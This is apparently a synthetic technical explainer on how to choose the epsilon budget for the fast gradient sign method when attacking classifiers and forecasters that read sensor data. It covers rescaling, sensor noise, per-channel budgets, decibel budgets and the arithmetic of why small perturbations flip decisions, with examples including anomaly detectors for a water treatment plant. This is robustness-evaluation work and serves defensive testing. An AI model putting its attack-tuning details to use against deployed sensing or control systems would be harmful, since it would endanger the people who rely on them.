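# Choosing the perturbation budget for the fast gradient sign method on non-visual sensor data

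## How the fast gradient sign method works and why sensor data raise a new question

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) tests how much a machine learning model's output changes when its input changes slightly. It moves every input value up or down by the same fixed amount, ε (epsilon), in whichever direction raises the model's error. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it for image classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It needs little computation because it takes only one step per input. *GENADA* (2026), a framework for generating attacks on time-series classifiers, still uses it as a baseline.

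The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the largest change the tester allows to any single value, in the units the model receives. The method does not set ε, so the tester has to choose it. What the test result means depends on that choice, because a large enough change defeats any model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for such tests, includes a sanity check that accuracy should fall to the level of random guessing under high distortion. For photographs, testers usually justify a small ε by arguing that a person cannot see the change. That argument has no obvious counterpart for an accelerometer trace, a heart signal or a record of a radio channel.

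### From a sensor reading to a gradient

Sensor data usually reach a model as a time series, an ordered set of real values (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*). A classifier returns a probability for each possible label, for instance "walking" or "climbing stairs". A forecasting model returns a number, such as the temperature an hour from now.

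A loss function then measures how wrong the output is. Classifiers commonly use cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Forecasting models often use the squared difference between the forecast and the true value.

Training and attacking both rely on the gradient of this loss, but with respect to different things. During training, the gradient shows how the loss changes with each weight inside the model, and the training procedure subtracts it from the weights to make the loss smaller. FGSM leaves the weights alone. It takes the gradient with respect to the input, which contains one number per reading: how fast the loss rises as that reading rises. As *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a paper on attacks against financial time series, explains, the attack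 adds where training subtracts, and so the loss goes up. The formula is

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where *x* is the original input, *x′* the altered one, *θ* the model's weights, *y* the correct answer and *J* the loss. The sign function returns +1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero.

The formula uses the sign of the gradient because ε limits the change to each reading separately. Close to the original input, the loss is roughly linear, so if *g*ᵢ is the gradient for reading *i* and *η*ᵢ is the change to that reading, the loss rises by about the sum of the products *g*ᵢ*η*ᵢ. Each change must lie between −ε and +ε, so the sum is largest when every reading changes by the full ε, with the same sign as its gradient. Researchers call this limit a max-norm constraint because the max norm measures a perturbation by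 its largest single change. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation within the limit for logistic regression, a classifier built on one weighted sum of the inputs. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates that perturbation.

The method can work without the true answer *y*. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked their test series using the model's predicted labels in the formula instead of the true test labels. This shortcut fails for a forecaster with squared loss, because the loss measured against the model's own forecast is zero, and so is the gradient.

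### One step by hand

Suppose a model receives four accelerometer readings measured in *g* (the acceleration of gravity) and the tester sets ε to 0.05 *g*. The gradients below are invented.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value (*g*) | 0.12 | −0.05 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| Gradient of the loss | 0.80 | −0.02 | −1.50 | 0.003 |
| Sign of the gradient | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
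| Change (*g*) | +0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Altered value (*g*) | 0.17 | −0.10 | 0.93 | 0.36 |

The gradient for reading 3 is 500 times as large as the gradient for reading 4, yet both readings move by 0.05 *g*. If every gradient were a thousand times larger, the altered values would be the same. If ε were 0.10, every change would double. The gradient sets the direction and ε alone sets the size. (A reading whose gradient is exactly zero stays where it is.)

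The straight-line estimate of the rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients, here 0.05 × 2.323, or about 0.116. Readings 1 and 3 account for 99% of that rise, although the other two readings move just as far. The step does not guarantee a wrong answer, because the loss may rise without changing the model's predicted label.

### Iterative, universal and transferred attacks

Iterative attacks replace FGSM's single large step with many small ones, recomputing the gradient each time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. It clips each value after every step to keep it within ±ε of the original. Projected gradient descent works on the same principle, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from many random points inside that range in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to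 Adversarial Attacks*. An iterative attack therefore has the same budget as FGSM but usually finds a more effective perturbation within it, so a model that withstands FGSM at some ε may still fail against an iterative attack at that ε.

These attacks compute a new perturbation for each input, whereas a universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that works on many inputs. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found such patterns that changed no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For two of the six image networks they tested, a single pattern changed the predicted label of more than 90% of images not used to compute it.

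All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model, because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. An attacker without that knowledge can compute the perturbation on a substitute model, and it often transfers, meaning that it also misleads the target model. In *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) trained several neural networks on separate portions of a set of handwritten digits, and at least 49% of the altered digits made for one network also misled another. Transferred perturbations are still a weaker test than white-box ones. The digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks kept more than 95% accuracy against transferred perturbations and about 89% against the strongest white-box ones.

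### The 2014 budgets and the reasons for them

Goodfellow and colleagues used three values of ε for their main demonstrations, on three kinds of image data, each with its own scale.

| Data | Scale of the input | ε | Reason given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph from ImageNet | 8-bit pixels, converted to real numbers | 0.007 | Size of the smallest bit | The network GoogLeNet changed its label |
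| MNIST handwritten digits | 0 to 1 | 0.25 | Pixels encode "ink" or "no ink" | 99.9% error for a shallow classifier, 89.4% for a deeper network |
| CIFAR-10 small photographs | Preprocessed, standard deviation about 0.5 | 0.1 | None | 87.15% error |

The reason for 0.007 is precision. A digital image commonly stores each pixel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, and so discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier has no good reason to respond differently to two inputs if every difference between them is finer than the data can record. Goodfellow and colleagues state this as a condition on ε: for problems with well-separated classes, the label should stay the same as long as ε is "small enough to be discarded by the sensor or data storage apparatus". (Their explanation of why classifiers react all the same is that many tiny changes add up.)

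On a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest step of an 8-bit image is about 0.004. The figure of 0.007 is the size of that step after conversion to the numbers that GoogLeNet receives, so it cannot be interpreted without knowing the conversion. It is also a borderline case for the argument, because one whole step is the smallest change an image file can keep.

The budget of 0.25 for MNIST, by contrast, is based entirely on what the pixel values mean. MNIST pixels run from 0 to 1, but nearly all of them are close to one end or the other, because each pixel records whether the pen left ink there. A change of up to 0.25 leaves a blank pixel at 0.25 or below and an inked pixel at 0.75 or above. The two remain distinct, so the digit is unchanged and a classifier should still recognise it. In 8-bit terms, this is a change of about 64 grey levels, compared with a single level for the ImageNet photograph.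 It is large enough to be preserved in storage and easily seen when the two pictures are compared.

Neither reason depends on human vision. Precision is a property of the recording equipment, and the ink argument depends on what the data encode. Goodfellow and colleagues do add that people can read the altered digits without difficulty, but a person can read a digit correctly and still notice that someone has changed it. The remark also only supports an argument they had already made on other grounds.

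*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018), a critique that Goodfellow co-wrote, describes the original purpose similarly. The 2014 measure was based on the idea that a change below a certain size should never alter an example's class. If that holds, a tester can apply one input's known label to every input nearby, and so score the model automatically on cases that nobody has labelled. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy meant this as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions to it would carry over to other problems, but Gilmer and colleagues judged that the solutions had not done so by 2018.

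### How human sight became the standard

The 2014 paper does describe perturbations in terms of human vision. It calls the ImageNet perturbation "imperceptibly small", and in a summary of earlier work it mentions altered images that the human eye could not tell from the originals. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) cites the paper for the expectation that adversarial perturbations be "indistinguishable to the human eye". In the 2014 paper, however, those words describe what Szegedy and others had observed on some datasets and do not set a requirement.

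Kurakin and colleagues, who took FGSM and ImageNet from the 2014 work, already based their budget on what people can see. They tried budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale and found that the largest ones made images unrecognisable even to people. For their remaining experiments they kept ε at 16 or below, because changes of that size look like slight noise, if people notice them at all, and still cause many errors. A budget of 16 is sixteen times the smallest step that the image file records, so only human perception can justify it, not the file's precision. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues likewise chose their limit of 10 so that the pattern would be "quasi-imperceptible", and Mądry and colleagues wrote that for images the set of allowed perturbations should capture perceptual similarity.

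This standard for images has drawn criticism. Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers and objected that a norm is a poor stand-in for perception. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, for example, is hardly noticeable but counts as a large change in any of the usual norms. They also looked for a real system in which an attacker would need an indistinguishable change and did not find a convincing one. But experiments with viewers can at least test whether people notice the changes an image budget allows. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports trials in which people did poorly at detecting the smallest perturbations but noticed those at 8/255, half of Kurakin's limit, easily enough that this budget may be too large.

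### What sensor data change

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues ran FGSM and the basic iterative method on 85 time-series datasets, including heart recordings, household electricity use and light spectra of coffee beans. They set ε to 0.1 "heuristically", following the two image papers by Goodfellow, Kurakin and their co-authors. Applying the precision argument would have meant examining the instrument behind each dataset, and applying the ink argument, what each signal means. A single value for all 85 datasets takes no account of differences in either, and the only 0.1 among the 2014 budgets had no stated justification.

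A budget borrowed from image research has no fixed size, because its size depends on how the data are scaled. In the 2014 paper, 0.1 was one fifth of a standard deviation of the preprocessed CIFAR-10 data; on Kurakin's scale, it would be a tenth of one grey level. Forecasting research has the same problem. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) tests budgets from 0.05 to 0.20 and describes them as 5% to 20% of the original magnitude. The size of a 5% change depends on whether it is calculated from the current reading, the sensor's full range or the signal's standard deviation. If it is calculated from the current reading, the change almost vanishes when that reading is near zero.

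Researchers have carried the word "imperceptible" over from images to sensor data along with the perturbation budget. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues use it for the noise that FGSM added to a heart recording, which they show as a line plot. Whether a reader can see the change depends partly on how the plot is drawn, and a cardiologist may look for features that another reader would overlook. In many installations nobody looks at the signal, and only another instrument or an automatic check could detect the change. In those cases, the sensor's smallest recordable step and its background noise matter more than how a graph looks.

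Researchers working on tabular data, meaning records with one named value per column, have already met a version of this problem. He et al., who count traffic-sensor readings as tabular, show FGSM applied to a photograph of a koala and to a patient record in a diabetes dataset. The change is hard to see in the photograph but obvious in the record, because each number in the record can be read on its own and has a known meaning. They conclude that tabular data need their own criteria and that no standard measure exists. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, likewise concludes that norm limits do not carry over directly, because a tiny change can still break a rule that any expert in the field would expect the record to obey.

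Under the 2019 checklist, researchers should think carefully about any norm bound they place on an attacker and justify it. This looked easy for photographs because they share a pixel scale and a person can look at the result. For sensor data, anyone who calls a perturbation small and invisible must first specify the units in which it is small and the observer who would not notice it.

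## What epsilon measures: scaling, units and signal strength

In the four-reading example, the model received accelerations in *g*, so a budget of 0.05 meant 0.05 *g*. Most models do not receive readings in physical units because training code usually rescales the data first, and FGSM applies ε to the rescaled numbers. To find how much acceleration or temperature a budget represents, a tester has to reverse the rescaling.

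Standardisation subtracts the mean of the training data from each reading and divides by the standard deviation, σ. Min-max scaling subtracts the minimum and divides by the range, *R*, so that values run from 0 to 1. The subtraction shifts the original and the altered reading equally, so it drops out of the difference between them. Only the divisor matters:

$$\text{change in physical units} = \epsilon\,\sigma \ \ \text{(standardised)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \epsilon\,R \ \ \text{(scaled from 0 to 1)}$$

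Dividing the result by the quantisation step, the smallest difference between two readings that the sensor can record, gives the change in steps.

### An accelerometer example

Suppose an accelerometer measures from −2 *g* to +2 *g* and stores each reading in 16 bits. Its 65,536 levels span 4 *g*, so one step is about 0.00006 *g*. Suppose also that the training readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 *g*.

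A real accelerometer with the same range and resolution can serve as a guide to the noise floor, which is the random variation in readings when the acceleration is constant. Kionix's *± 2g / 4g / 8g / 16g Tri-axis Digital Accelerometer Specifications* (2021) lists typical noise of 0.0007 *g* RMS (root mean square, the square root of the average squared fluctuation).

| What the model receives | ε = 0.1 in *g* | In quantisation steps | As a multiple of sensor noise |
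|---|---|---|---|
| Raw step counts | 0.000006 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Standardised readings | 0.03 | 490 | 43 |
| Readings in *g* | 0.1 | 1,640 | 140 |
| Full range scaled to −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 3,280 | 290 |
| Full range scaled to 0 to 1 | 0.4 | 6,550 | 570 |

The largest of these changes is 65,536 times the smallest, and "ε = 0.1" without units could describe any of them. On the 0-to-1 scale, the change is larger than the standard deviation of the training data. Even in standardised units, 0.1 is far too large for the precision argument that Goodfellow and colleagues made for photographs to apply, because one quantisation step corresponds to an ε of about 0.0002 and the sensor noise to about 0.0023.

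The figure of 0.4 *g* is correct if the code divided the readings by the sensor's full range. If it divided them by the range of the training readings, say from −1.1 to 1.4 *g*, the same ε would mean 0.25 *g*.

Quantisation steps are a poor unit for comparing budgets across sensors, because the size of a step depends on the sensor's settings. On the Kionix part, 0.03 *g* is about 490 steps at the ±2 *g* setting but 61 at ±16 *g*. In the part's 8-bit buffer mode, it is about two steps at ±2 *g* and a quarter of a step at ±16 *g*, where rounding would remove it. The conversion is also approximate for any single device, because Kionix allows the number of steps per *g* to vary by about 6% either way.

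Noise also depends on the sensor's bandwidth setting, which is the range of frequencies it passes. Manufacturers often quote a noise density, and Analog Devices' *Accelerometer Specifications* gives the total noise as the density times the square root of 1.6 times the bandwidth. With Kionix's density of 130 millionths of a *g* per √Hz, the noise is about 0.0008 *g* at a bandwidth of 25 Hz and 0.005 *g* at 1,000 Hz. The standardised budget of 0.03 *g* is therefore about 36 times the noise at 25 Hz but only six times the noise at 1,000 Hz. The ratio is higher for a quieter sensor. Analog Devices' *ADXL380* has a density of 20 millionths of a *g* per √Hz on two of its axes, which makes 0.03 *g* about 240 times the noise at 25 Hz.

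The datasheet also lists a constant error, the device's reading when there is no acceleration. It is typically within 0.025 *g* of zero but can reach 0.09 *g*. A change of 0.03 *g* is similar in size to an error that many devices already have. However, a constant error shifts every reading the same way, while FGSM raises some readings and lowers others.

Attack software does not supply any of these conversions. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, leave preprocessing to users and ask them to describe it when they publish results. But their example sentence for reporting results gives the software version, "eps of 0.3" and the resulting accuracy, but not the scale on which the 0.3 is measured.

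### One standard deviation for the dataset, the channel or the window

Recordings often have several channels, so the effect of a standardised ε depends on which readings were used to compute σ. Suppose three accelerometer channels have a standard deviation of 0.3 *g* and three gyroscope channels have a standard deviation of 60 degrees per second, all with means near zero. If the code pools all six, σ is about 42, in mixed units. An ε of 0.1 then moves the gyroscope readings by only 4.2 degrees per second but the accelerometer readings by 4.2 *g*, more than twice the largest value the accelerometer can report. If the code computes σ separately for each channel, the same ε moves the readings by 6 degrees per second and 0.03 *g*.

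Even when channels share a unit, one pooled σ can misrepresent how large a perturbation is on each channel. A limit of 0.03 *g* on every channel is a tenth of a standard deviation where σ is 0.3 *g*, but one and a half standard deviations on a quiet channel where σ is 0.02 *g*. For this reason, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), which studies a classifier for aligning particle accelerator components, uses a separate budget for each channel.

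A nearly constant channel causes the opposite problem when each channel is scaled by its own σ. Suppose a thermometer records hundredths of a degree and its training data have a σ of 0.02 °C. An ε of 0.1 then means 0.002 °C, a fifth of a quantisation step. The sensor cannot report a change that small, but a software test will still apply it because the model accepts inputs with many more decimal places. If the channel never varied during training, σ is zero and the division fails. Programmers commonly replace σ with 1, which makes the budget 0.1 °C, or add a tiny constant to it, which makes the budget almost zero.

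Many time-series models standardise each window, a short stretch of the recording, by its own mean and standard deviation, so the physical size of a given ε depends on how much the signal varies in that window. While a phone lies on a table, the only variation may be sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.0007 *g*, and an ε of 0.1 is then 0.00007 *g*, or about one quantisation step. In a window of running with a standard deviation of 0.6 *g*, the same ε is 0.06 *g*.

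This scaling also enlarges noise in flat signals. De Paepe, Janssens and Van Hoecke, in *Eliminating Noise in the Matrix Profile*, added the same amount of noise to three pairs of lines that differed only in slope. After per-window standardisation, the two lines in a pair were 7.61 apart for the flattest pair and 3.55 and 1.81 apart for the steeper ones. They derived the expected squared distance between two noisy recordings of one signal as

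$$(2m+2)\,\frac{\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

where *m* is the number of readings, σ_S the standard deviation of the signal and σ_N that of the noise. For a completely flat signal, σ_S is zero and the distance depends on *m* alone. Tiny noise and heavy noise look equally large to the model.

Per-window scaling also limits which inputs the model can receive, because every window has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A sign step on the standardised values generally breaks both conditions. If the pipeline then standardises the altered window again, part of the perturbation disappears. If every reading moves up by ε, the whole perturbation disappears, because standardising subtracts the new mean. The collimator study therefore perturbs the original signal and computes the gradient through the standardisation step, with each channel's budget in proportion to its standard deviation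 in that window. It also leaves unperturbed any zeros the code adds to fill a short recording, because they are not sensor readings that an attack could change.

Scaling a budget to the window can fail if the scaling factor is the variance, which has squared units. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025), a study of large pretrained forecasting models, multiplies ε by the variance of the input sequence to keep budgets consistent across series of different scales. For a window with a standard deviation of 0.3 *g*, an ε of 0.1 gives a limit of 0.009 *g*. If the file stores the same readings in thousandths of a *g*, the variance is 90,000 and the limit becomes 9,000 thousandths, or 9 *g*. Multiplying by the standard deviation would give 0.03 *g* in either case. The two rules agree only when the variance is 1.

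### Channels that move together

A single ε ignores correlations between channels, even when each channel has its own σ. Suppose two thermometers in one tank have a correlation of 0.95. Raising both by 0.1 standard deviations looks like a slightly warmer tank. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount looks less natural, because the two readings rarely move in opposite directions. Yet both perturbations have the same max norm and energy.

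*Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations* (Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by limiting a transformed perturbation, ‖Ωδ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the perturbation and the matrix Ω encodes what the tester knows about the features. A diagonal Ω gives each feature its own limit. An Ω derived from the inverse of the data's covariance matrix limits the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for both scale and correlation. By that measure, the perturbation that makes the two thermometers disagree is about six times as large as the one that raises both.

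Their evidence concerns defence and comes from malware detection, credit risk and spam, not from sensors. They trained models on perturbations of each kind, matched for average energy, and then attacked the models with methods from other studies. The models trained with non-uniform limits resisted these attacks better. This supports tailoring the limit to the data, but it does not establish which Ω suits a given set of sensors.

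### Clipping and on/off channels

FGSM can push a reading outside the sensor's range. If the accelerometer reads 1.99 *g* and FGSM adds 0.03 *g*, the result is 2.02 *g*, which is above the sensor's maximum of 2 *g*. Clipping reduces it to 2 *g*, so the reading changes by only 0.01 *g*.

The clipping limits have to be in the same units as the model input. With a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3 *g*, the range of ±2 *g* becomes about ±6.7 in standardised units. Limits of 0 and 1, which suit many image models, would invalidate this test because they would change a standardised reading of −1.2 to 0. That change is twelve times as large as an ε of 0.1, so any fall in accuracy would come mostly from the clipping.

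Some channels take only discrete values. *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) uses data from a water treatment testbed, where each record contains tank levels, flow rates, and the states of valves and pumps. A pump is either off (0) or on (1), so adding 0.1 produces a state that does not exist. The researchers judged a constant ε "not suitable" for such data and gave each type of channel its own step: 0.01 or 0.1 for sensors scaled from 0 to 1, 0.5 for valves, and 1 for pumps. They then clipped the results to the range from 0 to 1. They describe the sensor step as a percentage of the original value, but their formula adds it to the scaled reading, so it is a percentage of the sensor's range.

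These larger steps land on real states, but they are no longer small perturbations. A step either switches a pump or, after clipping, leaves it unchanged. For a valve, even the direction of the step is arbitrary, because it depends on how the states are numbered. The data code a moving valve as 0, a closed one as 0.5 and an open one as 1, so a positive gradient turns "closed" into "open" and a negative one turns it into "moving". In practice, most of the valves and pumps had a gradient of zero and did not change. With the weighted limit of Erdemir and colleagues, an attack can instead hold such channels fixed and perturb only the rest.

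### Epsilon in decibels

In wireless communication, the size of a signal generally matters less than its power relative to another signal, such as noise. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*, therefore express the FGSM budget as a ratio of energies. The signal-to-perturbation ratio is

$$\text{SPR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}\ \text{dB}$$

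where *x*ᵢ is an input value and *δ*ᵢ the change to it. If all *n* values move by ε, the perturbation energy is *n*ε². In standardised data the average squared value is 1, so the signal energy is *n*. The *n* cancels, leaving

$$\text{SPR} = -20\log_{10}\epsilon \qquad \text{and} \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-\text{SPR}/20}$$

The table below applies this to the example accelerometer at the four levels that Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) used to attack Wi-Fi sensing models in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*.

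| ε in standardised units | Signal-to-perturbation ratio | Perturbation energy as a share of signal energy | Change in *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40 dB | 0.01% | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 20 dB | 1% | 0.03 |
| 0.316 | 10 dB | 10% | 0.095 |
| 0.562 | 5 dB | 32% | 0.169 |

A higher ratio means a smaller perturbation. Some papers call this ratio SNR, which readers may mistake for a measure of the noise already in the recording. Others invert it. *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), a study of disguised radio signals, uses the perturbation-to-signal ratio, which is −20 dB when the ratio here is +20 dB.

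Flowers and colleagues derive a formula for ε that looks different because their signals are scaled differently. They set the average energy of one transmitted symbol to 1 and spread it over several samples, each made of two numbers. With eight samples per symbol, a signal-to-perturbation ratio of 10 dB requires an ε of about 0.079, compared with 0.316 in standardised units. The two perturbations are equally strong relative to their signals, although one ε is four times the other.

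The short formula holds only if every value moves by the full ε and the window has average energy. For other cases,

$$\text{SPR} = 20\log_{10}\frac{\text{RMS of the window}}{\epsilon} - 10\log_{10} r$$

where *r* is the share of values that move. If half the gradients are exactly zero, *r* is 0.5 and an ε of 0.1 gives 23 dB instead of 20. Clipping also raises the figure, because clipped values move by less than ε. The tester can avoid the approximation by computing the ratio from the altered data.

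Differences between windows have a larger effect. With one σ for the whole dataset, a window with almost no movement might have an RMS of only 0.1 in standardised units. An ε of 0.1 then gives 0 dB, so the perturbation has as much energy as the signal. For vigorous movement with an RMS of 2, the same ε gives 26 dB. A fixed ε therefore corresponds to a different decibel budget in each window. Standardising each window separately makes every RMS equal to 1, so a fixed ε gives the same decibel value throughout, but the change in *g* then differs between windows.

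The signal-to-perturbation ratio in decibels also depends on preprocessing. An accelerometer axis that points along gravity averages about 1 *g*, and that constant counts as signal energy until the mean is subtracted. If the readings have a standard deviation of 0.3 *g*, a perturbation of 0.03 *g* gives a ratio of about 31 dB on the raw readings and 20 dB after standardisation.

### Max norm and energy norm

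FGSM limits the max norm, whereas a decibel budget limits the energy norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) calls the energy norm a natural choice for wireless signals because it accounts for the power of the perturbation. The energy norm is ε√*n* when all *n* values change by ε, so a perturbation with an ε of 0.1 across a window of 300 standardised values has an energy norm of about 1.73.

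The same energy norm permits a change of 0.1 to each of the 300 values or a change of 1.73 to one value and none to the others. On the example accelerometer, that single reading would change by 0.52 *g*. A budget of 20 dB therefore hardly limits individual readings, whereas a max-norm budget of 0.1 limits the change to each one.

The choice of norm also determines which attack is strongest. With *g* for the vector of gradients and *δ* for the perturbation, the straight-line (linearised) rise in the loss is the sum of the products *g*ᵢ*δ*ᵢ. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that this sum cannot exceed the product of the two energy norms:

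$$\sum_i g_i\delta_i \le \|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The two sides are equal only when *δ* points in the same direction as *g*. For an energy norm of ε√*n*, the best step is therefore along the gradient itself and raises the linearised loss by ε√*n*‖*g*‖₂. The sign step raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Applying the inequality again, this time to the absolute gradients and a list of ones, gives

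$$\epsilon\sum_i |g_i| \le \epsilon\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2$$

so the sign step can at best draw level, and does so only if all the gradients have the same absolute size.

The four readings from the earlier example, where ε is 0.05 *g*, show the difference. Both perturbations below have an energy norm of 0.1 *g*.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Estimated rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
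| Gradient | 0.80 | −0.02 | −1.50 | 0.003 | |
| Sign step (*g*) | +0.050 | −0.050 | −0.050 | +0.050 | 0.116 |
| Step along the gradient (*g*) | +0.047 | −0.001 | −0.088 | +0.0002 | 0.170 |

The step along the gradient raises the estimate by 46% more than the sign step because it barely changes readings 2 and 4, which have little effect on the loss. It also moves reading 3 by 0.088 *g*, which exceeds a max-norm budget of 0.05 *g*. Its advantage depends on how unevenly the gradient is spread over the readings. If the gradient values follow a bell curve around zero, the advantage is about 25%, and a sign step needs roughly 2 dB more energy to match it. If one reading out of 300 dominates, the step along the gradient can raise the estimate up to about 17 times as much.

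These comparisons hold for the linear approximation of the loss. On a real network, the gradient changes over the course of a step, so either step may do more damage. But a tester who runs FGSM and reports the result only in decibels has tested only one perturbation pattern at that energy, and the inequality gives a reason to expect that another pattern with the same energy would do more harm.

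## Why a small epsilon can change the output

For the example accelerometer, an ε of 0.02 in standardised units is a change of 0.006 *g*. One such change hardly affects a model that receives hundreds of readings, so a large effect has to come from many changes acting together. Goodfellow and colleagues explained how this can happen. Their explanation depends on four conditions:

- The input has many values.
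- The model responds roughly linearly over the length of the step.
- FGSM chooses the signs so that every change pushes the output in the same direction.
- The combined push exceeds the decision's margin, which is the distance between the model's score and the value at which the label changes.

For a linear model, simple arithmetic shows how the conditions work together. For neural networks, researchers dispute the first two.

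### The shift in a linear score

A linear classifier multiplies each reading *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ and adds up the products and a constant. It chooses one label if the resulting score is positive and the other if it is negative. As with the loss, the score shifts furthest when every reading moves by the full ε and all the contributions have the same sign:

$$\Delta = \epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

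FGSM reaches this maximum because the gradient for each reading is that reading's weight times a factor common to all readings. The step turns a correct label into a wrong one whenever the score was closer to zero than Δ.

Goodfellow and colleagues write the same total as ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. The total grows with *n*, but the max norm of the perturbation stays at ε. They demonstrated the effect on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after an FGSM step of 0.25.

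For a forecasting model, the damage is the change in the forecast, since there is no label to flip. Suppose a model forecasts the next temperature as the average of the last 24 readings. The absolute values of its weights add up to 1, so a budget of 0.1 °C moves the forecast by at most 0.1 °C. Another model extends the latest trend by doubling the last reading and subtracting the one before. Its weights are 2 and −1, whose absolute values add up to 3, so the same budget can move its forecast by 0.3 °C, even though it uses only two readings.

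### How many decisions flip

The next example is an illustration with invented data. A linear classifier receives *n* independent standardised readings that follow a bell curve. All its weights have the same size, some positive and some negative, and their scale gives the score a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the score is the sum of the squared weights, so each weight must have the size 1/√*n*. The shift is then

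$$\Delta = \epsilon \cdot n \cdot \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} = \epsilon\sqrt{n}$$

With 500 readings and an ε of 0.1, the score shifts by 2.24 standard deviations, which is enough to flip the 97.5% of decisions whose scores were within that distance of zero.

If the signs are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The total then has a typical size of ε, regardless of the number of readings, and flips about ε/π of the decisions.

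| Share of decisions flipped | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 500 readings | 34.5% | 73.6% | 97.5% |
| FGSM, 24 readings | 7.8% | 19.4% | 37.6% |
| Random signs, 500 readings | 0.6% | 1.6% | 3.2% |

With 24 readings, the FGSM shifts are only 0.10, 0.24 and 0.49 standard deviations. Flipping half of all decisions requires an ε of about 0.03 with 500 readings and 0.14 with 24.

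In this model, even a perturbation no larger than the sensor's own noise changes some decisions. The example accelerometer's noise is about 0.0023 in standardised units. With 500 readings, random noise of that size flips about 0.07% of decisions, while an FGSM step of the same size flips about 4%. An FGSM budget of one quantisation step, about 0.0002, still flips 0.4%.

Equal weights give the largest possible shift for a given number of readings. If the weights follow a bell curve, the shift is about 20% smaller, and an ε of 0.05 flips 63% of decisions instead of 73.6%. If the model uses only 25 of its 500 readings, the same ε flips only 20%. The *n* in the formula is therefore better understood as the number of readings the model uses.

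### What correlation changes

Neighbouring readings from a sensor are rarely independent. Suppose every pair of the 500 readings has a correlation of 0.5, and the weights again give the score a standard deviation of 1. The result now depends on how the model combines the readings.

| Share of decisions flipped by FGSM | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent readings | 34.5% | 73.6% | 97.5% |
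| Correlated, model adds all readings | 2.3% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Correlated, model subtracts one half of the readings from the other | 47.3% | 88.6% | 99.8% |

Correlated readings rise and fall together, so the score of a model that adds them varies widely on clean data. The FGSM shift is small by comparison, about 1.4ε standard deviations of that score, and adding more readings with the same correlation hardly changes this figure. In a model that takes differences between readings, the common movement cancels, so the clean score varies little relative to the size of the weights. The same ε therefore shifts the score much further relative to its normal variation.

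Correlation between readings can lower or raise the flip rate. The rate is lower than it would be for independent readings when a model averages a slowly changing temperature, and higher when a model looks for small differences between redundant thermometers.

### Whether longer inputs make a model more vulnerable

In the 2014 argument, the shift grows in proportion to *n*, while in the illustration it grows with √*n*. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, deny that the number of inputs matters in itself. All three positions are consistent with the same formula for the shift because each compares the shift with something different.

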